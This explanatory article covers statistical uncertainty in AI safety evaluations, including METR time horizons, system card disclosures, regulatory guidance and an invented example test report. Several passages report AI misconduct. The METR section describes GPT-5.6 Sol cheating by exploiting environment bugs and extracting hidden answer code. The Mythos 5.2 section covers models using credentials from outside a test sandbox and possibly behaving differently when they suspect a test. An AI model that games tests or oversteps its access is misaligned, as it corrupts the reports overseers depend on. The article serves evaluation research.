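If time horizons double every four months, the Mythos interval covers about 11 months of progress. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR advises against reading much into small differences between models, such as whether one is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, as in other paired tests.

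METR treats human completion times as exact when it calculates its intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

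The shape of the curve is another assumption. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 models. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

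In November 2026, METR released new capability results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One open-ended task had models design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Longer tasks should narrow the uncertainty intervals for strong models, but tasks that need human judgement bring back the grading error that automatic checking avoids.

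### Three estimates from the same runs

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the scoring rule affected the result more than sampling error did. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

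| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

When cheating counts as failure, the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end. This spread is sampling error, which more long tasks would reduce. Changing only how cheating is scored multiplies the estimate by at least 24, and that gap could remain no matter how many tasks METR added.

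Leaving out the cheating attempts produces a very wide interval because it removes all the data for several long tasks. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. This method also assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as it did on similar tasks. If the model cheats mostly when it can't find an honest solution, the estimate of 71 hours is too high.

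Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model's honest skill, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success overestimates that skill, but may be relevant to someone worried about what a model can achieve by any means. All three methods depend on finding the cheating. METR's reviewers check runs that software or staff have flagged, and any cheating they miss counts as success.

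METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but it made an independent evaluation rely partly on the developer's own tests.

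METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, as part of its finding that the model was a low-risk improvement. The whole range was consistent with that finding. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, no single range could represent the disagreement between scoring methods.

### What system cards report

Developers publish system cards describing how they tested their new models. Readers need certain information about a test to judge the noise in its result. The table shows how much of this information Anthropic gave for three tests in the Opus 4 card.

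| | Planning trial | Harmful requests | Bioweapons questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | One task, 8–10 people per group | Tens of thousands of prompts | 33 questions |
| Runs per item | One plan per person | Not given | Not given |
| Sampling settings | Extended thinking available | With and without extended thinking | Not given |
| Interval | ±13 points, undefined | ±0.3 points, undefined | Not given |
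| Grader error | Not given | Not given | Described as high, no figure |
| Part in the decision | Too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3 | Compared with the previous model | 17 questions, against a threshold of 27 |

The meaning of "±" also matters for the test of harmful requests. Opus 4 gave harmless replies to 98.43% of the prompts (±0.30), and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 98.96% (±0.22). If the ± values are 95% margins of error and the two results are independent, the gap of 0.53 points is larger than the 0.37-point margin for the difference, so Opus 4 did worse. If they are standard errors, the gap is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

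The grading of the bioweapons questions was unreliable, but this is less of a problem. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions and needed 27 to reach the threshold, so it could have truly reached it only if graders had wrongly marked it down on at least ten questions.

More recent cards from Anthropic express some of the uncertainty in words. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes a small drop in election integrity results as within the margin of error. These statements show that uncertainty affected some of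 Anthropic's conclusions, but readers can't calculate anything from them without the underlying numbers.

When evaluating Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested how often models use files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1, on more than 1,800 scenarios. If each model had one independent run on each of 1,800 scenarios, the difference between the two lowest rates would have a standard error of 0.6 points. The observed difference of 0.2 points is therefore well within the range expected from chance, while the fall from 21% is not. But suspicion of being in a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of most recent Claude models. If that suspicion changed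 its behaviour, the low rate may not apply outside the test.

In the biology tests for the same model, 13 of 16 participants on one task said they couldn't have finished it within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The Wilson interval for that share is 57% to 93%. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic didn't say how high such results would have to be to cross its next threshold. Without that number, readers can't tell how close the model is to the threshold, even from a precise result.

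### An interval that includes the threshold

In the Opus 5.5 card, too, the threshold was known but the measurement was uncertain. Anthropic concluded that its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. In November 2026, METR published a review based on the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on Anthropic's benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

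The interval includes 2, so the company's speed-up could have been more or less than a doubling. METR also attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the 0.9 increase over the original pace, AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and applying the same share to the interval gives 1.4 to 2.4. The 80% figure is very uncertain, and METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate real progress.

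Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying the details could help other developers speed up their own work. thezvi objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. METR's estimate isn't a direct measurement of Mythos 5.2, because it included a newer internal model, but it makes it hard to defend a confident claim of being below a doubling.

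Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel weapons. Readers comparing conclusions from before and after the change need to check whether they address the same question.

### Differences between companies

Companies also differ in how much they disclose. Ho and Berg compared eight companies in June 2025 and found that Anthropic had reported ten biological risk tests for Opus 4 and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro were less comprehensive still. Automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

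Benchmark results are easier to compare and repeat, but scores on most of the public benchmarks were already close to the maximum. Tests with human participants may better reflect the real danger, but their small groups and unpublished rubrics make the error harder to estimate. Ho and Berg's counts measure the amount of testing on models from 2025, so they can't show which company reports uncertainty best.

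### Guidance for evaluators

None of the main guidance documents forces developers to publish a complete account of the error in a score.

| Document | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Clear objectives, suitable benchmarks, careful running of tests, and analysis and reporting of results | Voluntary; NIST released an initial public draft in January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Reproducible evaluations with internal and external validity, and safety margins | Voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
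| ICML 2026 position paper | Less noise and bias at each stage of safety research | Researchers' proposal |

NIST invited comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March 2026. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, so it would apply to a test like METR's but not to the planning trial or the laboratory study. NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. Its separate report on statistical models, AI 800-3, deals with calculating intervals.

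The EU Code applies to more kinds of evidence, including studies with human participants. It requires developers to show that their evaluations are rigorous, but two signatories could meet that requirement with quite different statistics.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (ICML 2026) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable test setups can make fair comparisons of attacks on models and defences against them impossible. The paper, which is mainly for researchers who study these attacks and defences, traces the problems through prompt selection, automated attacks, response generation and judging. It also discusses the practical reasons for these shortcomings and proposes guidelines for future papers.

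### A model report

The invented report below describes a test of whether a model helps with fraud. The developer wants to show that the model gives harmful help in fewer than 3% of cases. The judge flagged 3.0% of the 1,200 replies. The standard error of that figure would be 0.5 points if all the replies were treated as independent, but grouping them by scenario raises it to 0.7. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the estimate to 2.2% and raises the standard error to 0.9 points.

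| Entry | Text of the report |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The model gives usable help in fewer than 3% of direct requests for help with fraud. |
| Decision rule, fixed in advance | We will release the model without an extra filter only if the one-sided 95% upper limit is below 3%. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass about 80% of the time. |
| Model and settings | Model X, version of 3 March, with the product's normal instructions and no tools. Temperature 1, a new seed for each run and a limit of 2,000 tokens per reply. |
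| Items and runs | 300 scenarios that fraud investigators wrote separately, with two wordings of each and two runs of each wording: 1,200 replies. |
| Grader | One judge model at temperature 0, with published instructions. Two people labelled 1,100 of Model X's replies to other prompts. The judge flagged 90 of the 100 harmful replies and 10 of the 1,000 safe ones. |
| Result | The judge flagged 36 of 1,200 replies (3.0%). The corrected rate is 2.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.6–3.9% and a one-sided upper limit of 3.7%. |
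| What the interval includes | Variation between scenarios, wordings and runs, and uncertainty in the judge's error rates. |
| What it leaves out | Attackers who adapt their requests, conversations with several messages, and any change in behaviour when the model recognises a test. The judge's error rates may also differ on these prompts. |
| Scoring choices | We counted partial answers as harmful. Counting them as safe would lower the flagged share from 3.0% to 2.3%. We reran six requests after server errors and excluded no completed replies. |
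| Other attempts | We tested one earlier version of the model, and the judge flagged 4.1% of its replies. We tested the current version once. |
| Decision | The upper limit is above 3%, so we will release the model with the extra filter. |
| Data | A public file gives the scenario number, wording, run and verdict for every reply. |
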